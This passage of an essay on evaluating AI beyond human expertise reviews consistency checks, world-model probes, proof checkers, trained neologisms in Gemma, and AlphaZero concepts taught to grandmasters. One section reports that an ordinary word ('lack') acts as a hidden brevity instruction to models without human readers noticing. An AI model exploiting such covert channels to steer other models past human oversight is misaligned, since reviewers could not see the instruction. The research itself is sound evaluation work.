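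An evaluator could use recordings of earthquakes or starlight instead. Humans still build the instruments that record this data, even though they don't write it. A system can get no credit for predicting what an instrument missed, as early recordings missed the elephants' rumbles. The mix of files can also change which of two models scores higher, as the mix of letter and Latin questions did.

### Contradictions

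Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, start from a problem with chess engines. Anyone can see that an engine wins its games, but no person plays well enough to mark its judgement of a single position. People can still notice when two of its judgements cannot both be right. The general rule is that if some questions stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q:

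P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If the true answers to a set of questions must satisfy a known relation, and a system's answers break it, at least one of the system's answers is wrong. This holds even when the true answers are unknown. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

A violation can also set a lower bound on the error. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability a, and no rain a probability b, the two errors must total at least |a + b − 1|, whatever the right probability is. Someone who answers 70% and 50% is off by at least 20 percentage points in total, and we can calculate this without knowing whether it rains.

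Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, which scores positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at 0% after that move. Letting the engine search eight times as far reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers found up to nine times as many of the larger failures when they used a program to look for them instead of picking positions at random.

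The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts and tried to make the models more consistent. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that broke a rule by a wide margin, before and after the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Rule | Original prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
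| Rewording a question leaves the forecast alone | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of linked events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction fixed GPT-4's compliance with the rule it addressed, but compliance with the other two stayed the same or got slightly worse. Newer models probably break these rules less often than GPT-4, but a developer who trains a model to pass the known checks still can't assume that it has become consistent in general.

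True answers can't contradict each other, so a contradiction proves an error, but many sets of false answers are also consistent and would pass every check. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gives a question and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Her answers don't change when a question is reworded, and they obey Bayes' rule, because 50% of 50% is the same whichever event comes first. A chess engine that calls every position a draw passes all of Fluri's chess checks. The experiment in which models graded their own answers also could not show that consistent answers were true.

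People also have to supply the rules for these checks. Fluri and colleagues had to know that pawns move in only one direction to see that they should leave them out when rotating the chessboard. They also had to check that a reworded question still meant the same thing. Nobody can write a check for a relation that no person has noticed, even if a system has learned it.

### The taxi driver's map

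Consistency can also show what a system has learnt about a place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north, north-west and east. The networks never saw a map, but the next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time.

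Vafa and colleagues use a game to show that making legal moves can be a poor test of whether a player knows the state of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is closed only when it is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their own tests check continuations further ahead. If two routes end at the same corner, the same onward journeys are possible from both, so a network that has the map should accept the same continuations after each. They call this sequence compression. If two routes end at different corners, some journey must be possible from one and not the other, and the network should accept that journey only after the route that allows it. A network that accepted every turn everywhere, like the forecaster who always says 50%, would pass the first test perfectly and fail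 the second.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi networks were very far from having recovered the map of the city. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained flyovers that don't exist and streets running in impossible directions. The networks also broke down when forced to take detours.

That conclusion turned out to be wrong for the network that had learnt from random drives around Manhattan, which had a good map and was using it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also edit that activity so that the network behaved as if the taxi had moved next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network then chose the right final turn more than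 half the time.

The network made errors because it lost track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination. These situations made up 0.1% of its training and 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-corner test. The network represented the shared corner correctly in every pair, including the 94 on which it failed the test.

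When they strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The same-corner score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect, so either the repair was incomplete or something else was also wrong. Two other networks, trained on shortest routes or nearly shortest ones, did much worse:

| Training rides | Intersections identified reliably | Reached goal despite detours | Same-corner score |
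|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Nearly shortest routes | 17.1% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random drives | 99.6% | 63.1% | 0.52 |

For the networks in the top two rows, the original verdict looks right. A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what, and here a network with no map and a network that had one but still got lost produced the same kind of contradiction. The second is another case of an auxiliary factor hiding an ability. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi tests on journeys that needed no longer planning than the training rides, so that a failure would more likely mean the map was at fault.

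These tests need an accurate map, though not an answer for every question. Vafa and colleagues had to know which routes meet at the same corner, and Beckmann and colleagues had to know the intersections before they could look for them. Neither method would work for a system that models something nobody has mapped.

In 2025 Vafa and three colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions very well. They then trained it a little more to state the force on each planet. Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. The network's forces didn't follow that law, and when the researchers fitted formulas to its answers, they got different formulas for different sets of solar systems. The network had apparently learnt to predict orbits without learning the law behind them.

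That is a limitation in a system people hope will discover laws of nature. But Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he would have failed the force test too. The researchers tested for Newton's law because people know it and find it useful. If a network had found some other compact way to describe orbits, researchers would have to devise a different test for it.

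### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can verify that a proof is correct, which a consistency check can't do. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement is true, provided the axioms are sound and the checker has no bug. This requires no human grader, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how strange its method is, or whether any person can follow it.

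People still have to write the statement to be proved, and a mistake there can spoil the result. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that n − 1 is always less than n is therefore false, because it fails when n is 0, and a prover that fails to prove it has not made an error. A statement can also ask for too little. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. A checker will accept the proof, and only a reader who knows what the author meant will notice that it is worthless.

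Someone also has to choose the theorems. The number of theorems proved is useless as a measure, because a program can prove 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. Proof length is no better, since a dull theorem can have a long proof. An evaluator could instead score a theorem by how much it shortens the proofs of other theorems, but choosing those other theorems still depends on human taste. Mathematicians choose problems because they are curious about them or need them for something else, and a prover with different interests might produce many correct theorems that no mathematician wants to read.

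## Asking about concepts that human languages have no word for

Consistency checks and proof checkers need no answer key, but a person still has to write the rule or theorem using concepts she already has. If a machine sorts the world using a distinction people have never drawn, ordinary exam questions will not test for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines often divide up the world differently, and that researchers should respond by making new words.

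Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim picture two overlapping sets, H for the concepts that people have and M for the concepts that machines have. Some concepts belong only to H and some only to M, and they expect even the shared ones to differ on closer inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call it "sentiment" with a small M, as a reminder that it only partly matches what people mean by the word. When an examiner asks a model whether a review is positive, the model answers using its nearest concept, and a high score can hide the cases where that concept differs from the human one.

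Their example of a concept that only a machine had comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game, which it won, astonished the commentators. AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board for which Go players had no concept, in which case nobody could have written a question about it beforehand.

### Two replies to the argument

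Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, rather than close with more data and larger networks. The gap seemed to narrow as language models went from struggling to write a coherent paragraph to writing good emails, poems and code, but they argue that this was only because machines were catching up. Models still react to things that make no sense to people, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that completely changes the response. And a machine that outperforms people can do things that people do not yet know how to do.

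A superhuman result is a reason to look for a superhuman concept, but it doesn't show that there is one, because a machine can outperform people by using the same concepts and calculating more. Early chess engines, for example, used human chess knowledge and won by examining far more moves.

A different critic accepts the gap but thinks longer descriptions in existing words will do. Some of the paper's own examples support this view. The paper gives the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong* as words that English lacks, then explains both in English in a line or two. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may always be possible, but they point out that people without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse" from it.

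This is a good argument for new words in a conversation that will last for years. It matters less in an exam, where the examiner can write a whole paragraph for each question if somebody knows what to put in it. The experiments with new words give some evidence of how often a description is good enough.

### Training a word into a frozen model

Inside a language model, each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. A neologism, in this research, is a new word made to stand for a concept that a machine has and people lack, or the reverse. To train one, the researchers freeze all the model's existing weights and then:

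1. add a new token to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word
2. write prompts that use the new word in an ordinary sentence, such as "Give me a ___ answer"
3. pair each prompt with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't
4. adjust the numbers in the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the first response more probable than the second

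The fourth step works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour. Without some terms that refer back to the original model, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β · ln [P(wanted response) / P(unwanted response)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Rasch model, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the two responses are equally probable and 0.10 if the wanted response is ten times as probable. The new word gets its meaning entirely from the examples, and because everything else stays frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

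Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained three new words into Gemma, one of Google's smaller models. The first was for controlling the length of answers. Gemma is bad at writing long answers of a requested length, and on the test questions it never kept to a requested range of several hundred words. When the researchers replaced "ensure" in the instruction with the new word, which they had trained on answers that did and did not keep to the range, many more of Gemma's answers had the right length.

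The second word was for diversity. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several answers to each question, each time seeing its earlier answers and being told to write a different one. In the training data, each later answer was marked as preferred to the one before it. As a test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Guessing evenly at random finds the number within ten guesses 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 guesses only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it succeeded far more often.

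The third word was meant to convey one of the machine's concepts to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. When they used the new word to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, they got a rich and effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The researchers had not trained the word with "not", so it had combined with ordinary English. The refusal was consistent with Gemma's scoring, since it often gave refusals the lowest scores. "Good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and "not good" ones 3.2, a modest gap, though Gemma gives most answers a 4.

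Length and diversity were already human ideas, so only the third new word tests whether a neologism can reveal a machine's concept. Even then, people can describe what they learned in plain English, namely that Gemma favors enthusiasm and disfavors refusals.

### A word that only machines understand

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the idea by asking the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts into a version of Gemma 3, using examples of the behaviour but no definitions. The model still described the word trained on wrong answers as standing for a lack of coherent or meaningful answers, "like a digital shrug".

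A model can invent such an explanation, so the researchers tested each one by replacing the new word in the prompt with the explanation. A correct explanation should change the answers in the same way the word did. The table shows how far each version of the prompt moved Gemma's ordinary answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the difference between them. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

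| Concept | New word | Description in English | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A second model wrote a description of each new word from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about it. On average, the descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the critic who thinks that existing words are enough. But the seven concepts came from English, so it is not surprising that English can express them.

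Another experiment in the same study used a concept that has no everyday name. The researchers called an answer "likely" if Gemini, the stronger model, gave it a higher probability than it gave a reference answer. People have no clear idea of what makes an answer likely in this sense. When the prompt used a new word for this concept, 67% of Gemma's answers met the definition, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. For short answers, which anybody can describe, examples did better than a new word, by 92% to 74%. So the word helped where a person would have found it hard to write instructions, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would predict. However, the experiment didn't compare the word with a good description. Someone who uses the word can also get likely answers without learning what they have in common.

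The oddest finding is that asking for "a lack answer" made two models reply more briefly. Gemma had listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word it was trained to associate with one-sentence answers. When the researchers used "lack" in their requests, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. They judged for themselves that people would not understand the word this way, and a test might show that some people also reply curtly to such a strange request. But if they are right, exam questions may contain ordinary words that act as instructions to a machine without any human reader noticing.

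### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network that has learnt without human examples is a better place to look for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from the program and teach them to people.

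AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and of inferior lines it considered. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept is more present in it, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They looked for the simplest list of weights, v, such that at every step:

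v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. "Simplest" means that the sizes of the weights have the smallest possible sum, which leaves most of them at zero. The formula as written would hold even if all the weights were zero, so any working version must require some gap between the two sides. For concepts that help AlphaZero avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

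To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions on which AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version of itself chose different moves. Most of the resulting vectors were still useless or familiar, so they filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught. For each concept, the researchers found an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing it, trained the snapshot on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Snapshots trained this way improved faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

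Second, a concept had to be new. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own, then tried to rebuild each vector from each set of recordings. They kept a vector only if they could rebuild it better from the recordings of AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

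Four players then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or explanation for any concept, or learned which puzzles belonged together.

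| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea involved. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero's plan was to move it further, to attack, and bring it back to the grandmaster's square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. That pawn move looks harmless but weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count, and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Grandmasters know all the parts of this plan but would not normally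 combine them.

The gain is encouraging, but the players had no control group. The student networks did, since they were also tested after training on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for surprising moves. They doubt that this explains much of the gain, since top players search for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown whether they were right.

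Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, the gains and losses they describe imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, but with four players and 13 concepts it is less certain than reported.

AlphaZero may play differently from humans because of its circumstances as much as its concepts. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that narrow what they consider. They also get tired, so they simplify a winning position to finish the game and complicate a drawn one in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero learnt against an opponent as good as itself, and nothing in its training rewarded a quick win.

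The puzzles are the most useful part of the study for an examiner because they tested players on concepts that had no names, and the players could answer without being given names for them. Schut and colleagues think such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and that a truly new one may need a new word. But a set of examples can show a concept before anyone has a word for it, as ARC's coloured grids show a rule.

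### How different are machine concepts?

AlphaZero also provides evidence against a wide gap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The method compared the network with concepts that people had already named, so it could find overlap but could not measure how much lay outside it. The later study tried to measure this by counting the independent patterns of activity that each set of games produced in one late layer. AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%, though the count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

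Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as image models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggest that all these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. If that is right, machine concepts should become easier to translate as models grow, as the first critic of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expected.

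Two networks use different internal numbers to represent the same item, so researchers compare which items are close together in each network. Suppose a tiger is at distance 1 from a lion and 9 from a bus in one network, and at distances 1 and 2 in another. The lion is nearest in both, so comparing nearest neighbours shows perfect agreement, but comparing distances shows that the first network separates animals from vehicles much more sharply.

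Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the dispute comes from this difference between tests. The hypothesis is that models agree in the strictest sense, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, one of the loosest kinds of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested agreement at several degrees of strictness. Larger models agreed more on how items connect, even across the whole collection, but the trend weakened as the tests required closer agreement on distances.

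Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raised a different problem: larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but a score that compares the whole pattern of similarities largely stopped growing. They concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they call an Aristotelian view. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the growth in the whole-pattern score, because it was applied to the best match among many pairs of layers. They regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question.

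*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

Even perfect agreement about similarity would not prove that two minds share a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a puzzle from philosophy called the disjunction problem. Suppose a mind enters some state whenever it meets a horse, and also when it meets a cow on a dark night. The state could mean "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Knowing when the state occurs is not enough to tell which it means. Similarly, two people can agree that a whale is more like a shark than a sparrow and still disagree about whether a whale is a fish.

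Most of these comparisons also involve models trained on photographs and sentences produced by people, so some of their agreement may come from that shared human source and not from reality. That explanation does not apply to AlphaZero, but AlphaZero plays by the same rules and for the same goal as humans, and any strong player needs to notice a king in danger.

An examiner has fairly good reason to expect a current model to agree with people about which things are alike, but much less reason to expect agreement about exactly where a category ends. Questions about borderline cases are therefore more likely to reveal differences.

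### The part a model can put into words

An examiner could also ask a model to describe its concepts, as the researchers did with Gemma's new words. Its answer depends on how much of its internal activity it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tried to measure this, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers calculated, for every token in the vocabulary, the direction in the network's activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are active at any moment beyond what chance would produce. When they told the model to think about citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, the direction for "orange" became active, though the word never appeared in the output.

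They then recorded the model's internal activity for a particular concept, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and split it into the part made up of these directions (the verbal part) and the rest. The verbal part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but it had more influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and the researchers swapped the internal activity for one sport with that for another. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the verbal part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

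The 93% figure describes how the model stores concepts that have English names, such as "lightning" or "rugby", because those are the ones the researchers chose. It is not the share of the model's concepts that have no words, and it gives no direct evidence about such concepts. Much of the activity outside the verbal part seems to keep track of grammar. The method also covers only words that are a single token, so it can miss concepts with longer names. People can't describe most of what their own brains do either, such as how they recognise a face.

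The study shows that a model can use a distinction without activating the word for it. When a sentence called for an adjective next, Claude supplied one, but the direction for the word "adjective" stayed inactive. When the researchers asked which part of speech came next, that direction became active while Claude read the same sentence. Fluent speakers similarly follow grammatical rules they cannot state. An examiner who relies on a model's descriptions will therefore underestimate it, and should also test what it does.

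### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

Gemma's new words and AlphaZero's plans were unfamiliar, but people could get some grip on them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that this is no accident. His target was the idea that different cultures, or different creatures, might have systems of concepts so unlike ours that we could never understand them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

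1. To have a system of concepts is to have a language, or something like one, so two systems differ completely only if nobody can translate between them.
2. To treat a stranger's noises as a language, we have to think that the stranger uses them to say things, many of which are true.
3. We have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true except through translation. We understand that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white because we can say, in our own language, what it takes.
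4. Evidence that we could never translate the noises would therefore be equally good evidence that they are not a language.

It follows that we could never have reason to say both that something is a mind with concepts and that its concepts are completely beyond our understanding. Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that the idea of such a mind makes no sense. He also considered a chain of translators. We might understand Saturnians, who claim to understand Plutonians, whom we can't understand at all. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. An evaluator who asks one AI model to explain another has the same difficulty. The test that replaced Gemma's new word with its description is a partial answer, because it checks the translation by its effects.

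One objection is that we might understand enough of a stranger's talk to be sure it is a language, yet be unable to translate the rest. Davidson replied that even then we could not say clearly that the stranger's concepts differ from ours. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats, so your companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To interpret him at all, you have to assume he is right about most things, and you can then explain the remaining disagreement as either an odd belief or an odd concept.

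If your companion calls one ketch a yawl, you can't tell whether he has misjudged the boat or means something different by the word. But if he sorts a hundred boats in good light and at close range, and calls every ketch a yawl, a difference in meaning is a much better explanation than a mistake. Examiners can run this kind of test on a machine thousands of times. Davidson could still say that by then you have translated your companion's word, and he could say the same about AlphaZero's concepts. Its plans had no equivalent in chess vocabulary, but the players shared its rules and its goal, and they seem to have learnt some of the plans from examples. The lack of existing words for those concepts therefore doesn't show that they can't be translated.

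Thomas Nagel pressed the objection further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could talk with adults about many things but could never understand some of what adults know, such as the theory of relativity. A philosopher among them who reasoned like Davidson would wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand. We may likewise be unable to understand some of what another mind knows.

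Nagel's case is convincing about partial failure, which is what matters in an exam. It leaves Davidson's argument about total failure mostly intact, because the children in his example can tell that the adults have minds from everything the two groups share. Davidson's argument gives a reason to doubt the claim that no test written by people could measure a machine's mind. Anyone confident that the machine has a mind must have some evidence of it, and a test can start from that evidence. But the argument doesn't guarantee that a test can measure a given ability, and an examiner may understand nearly everything a system does and still miss what it does best.

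### Starting from arithmetic

In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published *Lincos*, a language for radio messages to another civilisation that might have nothing in common with us except, he hoped, mathematics. It begins with numbers as series of pulses, and introduces signs such as "greater than" through many true examples. It then moves from arithmetic to algebra and logic, and uses signals of different lengths to introduce time. Later chapters present imaginary people who ask and answer each other's questions, to give the receiver an idea of how humans behave.

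The receiver has to infer what each sign means from examples, and as in ARC, the examples always fit more than one rule. Three pulses are more than two, but they also take longer to send, so the receiver might take the sign for "greater than" to mean "lasts longer than" until a later message rules that out. *Lincos* therefore assumes that its author and the receiver find the same rules simple.

Freudenthal's imaginary people also judge one another's answers. In one exchange, a speaker asks which number, multiplied by 4, gives 10. Another answers 10/4, and the first speaker calls the answer bad. Freudenthal had separate words for "false" and "bad", and this answer is true but bad, only because people prefer fractions in lowest terms. A receiver could check the arithmetic without ever working out that preference.

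## Human values in the test and in the grading

Examiners often make judgements like the one against 10/4 in *Lincos*, such as marking a reply down for being too long or too blunt. These judgements determine what counts as a good answer for every candidate. Some researchers now also try to test what the candidate itself values. This is a separate matter, because a simple program could pass an exam based on human values without having any, and an exam might never test the strong preferences a system does have.

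### Claims that contain a value judgement

The first problem also arises in research on well-being. In "Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?" (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a scientific claim "mixed" if it states an empirical relationship and the definition of at least one of its terms depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with data, but first they have to decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful from hour to hour or being satisfied with life as a whole. A commuter who hates the train but loves the house it takes them home to would count for the claim on the first definition and against it on the second.

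Researchers could remove the value judgement by replacing "well-being" with "the score on this questionnaire". The claim would then be purely factual, but people could no longer use it to judge whether commuting is bad for them. Alexandrova accepts mixed claims as legitimate science, provided researchers make the value judgements explicit, check whether they are disputed and consult the people the research affects.

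Whether "capable" is a mixed term depends on the rest of the sentence. "Model B is more capable than Model A" is usually a mixed claim, but "This model can factor 50-digit numbers" is not, because what counts as a factor is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the two models answer 100 medical questions. A gets 90 right and declines to answer the other 10, while B gets 94 right and gives confident wrong answers to 6. If each wrong answer loses k marks, A scores 90 and B scores 94 − 6k, so A scores higher when k is more than two-thirds. Two doctors could agree about which answers are right and still disagree about which model is more capable, because they disagree about how bad a confident mistake is.

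As a rough way to recognise a mixed claim, the doctors suggest asking whether people who agreed on all the results could still dispute it because they care about different things. "Intelligent" is mixed in ordinary use, since it is partly a word of praise, and Chollet admitted that people would withhold it from a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own. Legg and Hutter tried to define it without any value judgement. Their choice of reference machine is arbitrary, but not necessarily a value judgement, because a programmer can pick a machine without thinking that mazes matter more than card games. Anyone who has to defend that choice, though, will probably end up talking about which environments are worth doing well in.

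Single scores make value judgements hard to see. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, gives two examples from 2022. OpenAI reported one "win rate" for InstructGPT, which reduced many people's varied preferences to a single number, and Anthropic combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in one accuracy figure. A model that became more helpful and less honest could keep the same combined score. *Governing AI through character* calls this kind of reduction "moral compression", and points out that values such as helpfulness and honesty can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups.

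### Why an exam should contain human values

Human values still belong in exams, because people usually set an exam to help them make a decision. The hospital that wants a model to answer its letters needs polite replies, and politeness is a human convention. A mind that found politeness baffling would still have to be polite to the patients. Testing for this is fair, just as it is fair to test a bridge with the loads that people will put on it.

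In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) take a similar approach to awareness, which they define as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They want to compare systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images. They reject "human-level" as a standard because it assumes that all systems lie on one scale. They ask "What needs to be there for the system to do x?" rather than how closely the system resembles a person. Their method does not use the human mind as the model for other minds, but somebody still has to choose x, and a fire service will choose putting out fires that threaten people.

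The mistake comes later, when someone treats the score as a fact about the system's nature. If a model's letters are cold, the hospital can conclude that the model shouldn't write to patients, but not that it lacks compassion or intelligence. The hospital avoids anthropocentric bias because its purpose gives it a reason to use human standards, but that reason supports only conclusions about whether the model suits the purpose.

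This defence leaves open whose values the exam should contain. Patients may want frank letters, lawyers cautious ones and managers short ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose settling such conflicts with a citizens' assembly, and they tested the idea by simulating citizens with profiles drawn from the US census. Simulation is quick, but it produces the views a model attributes to Americans rather than the views Americans report themselves. Consulting the people affected, as Alexandrova advises, would take longer but make this mistake less likely.

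The defence also covers only purposes that somebody has thought of. An exam for letter-writing will not show that a model can break into the hospital's computers. Safety evaluators test for that separately, but their exams also depend on human values, because they look for what people would consider harm. A system might do something damaging that no evaluator has imagined, and then there would be no x from which to design an exam.

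### Giving a model a questionnaire

To find out what a model itself values, researchers often start from surveys written for people, such as the World Values Survey, which asks respondents in many countries about religion, family and politics. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) groups its human respondents into five types according to psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, and compares models with these types. One type, the "Dynamic Challenger", scores high on power, stimulation and self-direction and accounts for about 10.5% of people. Any model can be placed among these types, but the placement may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Researchers call this the question of measurement invariance.

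Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results hold up. They gave surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one experiment they used 180 questions with four possible answers and data from 15 countries. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number.

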